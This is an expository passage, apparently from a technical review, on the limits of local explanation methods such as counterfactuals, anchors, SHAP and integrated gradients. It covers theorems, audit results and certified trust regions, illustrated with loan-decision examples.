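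Günther and colleagues' definition of informativeness sometimes excludes facts that a user would value. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with a $4,000 balance and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have reversed the decision. If the bank also guarantees that no smaller change to any single feature would have done so, she knows that the model would refuse her at every balance between the two. For complex classes of classifiers, the definition still counts this counterfactual as uninformative, because the guarantee covers only applicants who match her other features, and random applicants almost never share her exact age and income. The guarantee still helps her, because she is asking about her own application.

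A similar objection applies to anchors. If a rule has a precision of 0.99, a random person it covers will probably get the same decision as the applicant. The rule is still uninformative for deep trees, because any finite sample could fall entirely among the 1% of exceptions. The theorems concern what a user can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only very probable to future work.

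A precision of exactly 1 provides certainty, but sampling can't establish it. Fixing every feature trivially achieves it, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out, but the rule then covers only people identical to the applicant. Researchers in formal explainable AI instead derive guaranteed explanations from a model's internals. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes how much computation such explanations require as a central theme of the field.

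### Collecting many explanations

The negative results still hold if a consumer group pools explanations from thousands of applicants. They apply to any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or weak counterfactuals, because a complex function can match each one within its own small part of the input space.

They also hold for imperfect anchors that don't overlap. Overlapping anchors can reveal more. Suppose applicants' balances are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. One applicant receives the rule "balance under $10,000: deny", with a precision of 90%, and another receives "balance under $2,000: deny", with a precision of 50%. The first rule's precision implies that the bank approves 10% of all applicants. The second implies that it approves half of those with less than $2,000, which is also 10% of all applicants. The bank must therefore refuse practically everyone with more than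 $2,000.

Checking explanations against pooled decisions is also difficult. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple classifier plus the region where it is supposed to hold. An auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, and estimates how often the simple classifiers mispredict decisions inside their regions. The estimate requires other people from the sample to fall inside the same regions, so smaller regions require more data. For example, a region that spans half the population on each of 30 independent features contains about one person in a billion.

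Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations this way when a model has many features. An auditor with more access could choose inputs inside a region and test the explanation on them. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a local classifier.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a narrower task, in which a user wants to know which of two behaviours a classifier shows near the query point. For instance, the score might rise or fall as the applicant's balance increases. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

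- The baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the range that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Any rule that uses the attribution to decide between the two behaviours has a lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and another over all models with the second. These two chances add up to at most 1, the total a coin flip achieves.

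With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the score at the query point minus the average score over the baseline. Two functions can have the same score at the query point even though one rises near it and the other falls. Changing the functions farther away can also give them the same average, so they get the same attribution. The attribution then fails to distinguish them in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem implies only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

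This is a worst-case result, so an attribution could still be right about most models. For example, among models with score ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for 31% of models if the baseline is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. If the baseline is always 0.8, the figure is only 2%. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for such families between 25% and 50%, but their printed conditions also allow a baseline that is always 0.8, so their result needs a further assumption, such as a baseline that averages zero.

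They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect and identify the features with large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to continuous values sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods performed close to random guessing. These networks came from ordinary training on real data, so the failures also occur outside functions built as counterexamples.

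Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a feature matters for small enough changes, a guarantee that SHAP and integrated gradients lack. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and a limit on the model's curvature would make it possible to work this out.

### Uncertainty near a winding boundary

A user might also want to know which explanations to distrust. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) introduces GPEC, which gives each attribution an uncertainty estimate that rises with the complexity of the nearby decision boundary.

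GPEC measures the distance d between two boundary points along the boundary itself, and sets their similarity to exp(−λd). If the boundary is a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the circle. With λ = 1, their similarity is 0.04, compared with 0.14 if a flat boundary joined them. To compare two inputs, GPEC averages these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points near each input. It then predicts the explanation at a new input from known explanations at similar inputs, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. A winding boundary lowers the similarities and so raises the uncertainty.

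Hill and colleagues tested whether GPEC's estimate of an explanation's uncertainty follows the classifier's complexity. They penalised complexity during training, which should produce simpler classifiers. The average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on German credit data and from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data, but it barely changed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the estimate tends to follow complexity, but they don't show that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong more often. GPEC also works from a sample of boundary points, so it can miss a narrow region of the other class.

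### Replies to the theorems

Günther and colleagues accept that local explanations can help people debug models and explore data. A developer who sees snow highlighted in a photograph of a wolf can replace the snow and run the classifier again. For this purpose, the explanation only has to suggest a test worth running, and a false lead does little harm. But this use doesn't show what the explanation itself reveals about the classifier. The developer draws the conclusion from the new test, which someone who receives only a refusal letter can't run.

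Knowing the model class does meet the theorems' condition, because it makes F smaller. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden classifier uses a particular feature, such as postcode. If the auditor knows the classifier is linear, a single strong counterfactual is enough. The shortest path to a flat boundary runs parallel to the classifier's weight vector, so the counterfactual changes the postcode only if the postcode has a nonzero weight.

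Without explanations, the auditor could query random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. In the worst case, anchors for linear classifiers may give the auditor no information beyond the decisions, but typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries in experiments. These results assume that the bank reports its explanations honestly. They also fit the conjecture that useful explanations require a simple classifier, since one counterfactual reveals the relative sizes of all the weights in a linear classifier.

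A certified bound on smoothness also meets the theorems' requirements, provided it limits the right quantity. A bank could report the gradient along with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradients informative even when the function may curve sharply outside the radius. In the one-feature example, a curvature limit of 1 between 0 and 0.5 guarantees the change of class.

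A bound on the slope alone doesn't make gradients informative, although it can still guarantee a surrogate's accuracy. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, show that a linear surrogate with slopes α, which matches the classifier at the query point, has an error of at most θ within the distance

r = θ / (‖α‖ + L)

where L is the steepest slope the classifier can have. With a surrogate slope of −1, L = 1 and θ = 0.1, the distance is 0.05. A surrogate that simply repeats the score at the query point has α = 0, so its guarantee extends to 0.1. The guarantee comes from the bound, and adding the gradient makes it worse. If the curvature is at most 1, by contrast, the line with slope −1 stays within 0.1 of the score up to a distance of 0.45.

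When no bound is available, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the largest box around the query point in which every sampled input meets a chosen standard of fidelity. If 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the box fails, though failures could still lie in a small region that the samples missed. In a test with ten features where the correct box extended 0.1 in each direction, one search strategy with 1,000 queries per box returned boxes that extended 0.11 on average. On real data, the boxes were typically much larger for LIME than for SHAP, as one would expect, because SHAP values are shares of a score and work poorly as slopes for predicting other scores.

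Querying a classifier directly shows what it does on chosen inputs, without inferring this from an explanation. One query shows whether $15,000 would be enough, however complex the model is. Questions about a whole range require more queries and a bound on the slope. Suppose the score never changes by more than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the score by 0.01. A change of that size takes at least a fifth of the range to build up, so eleven random queries will detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.
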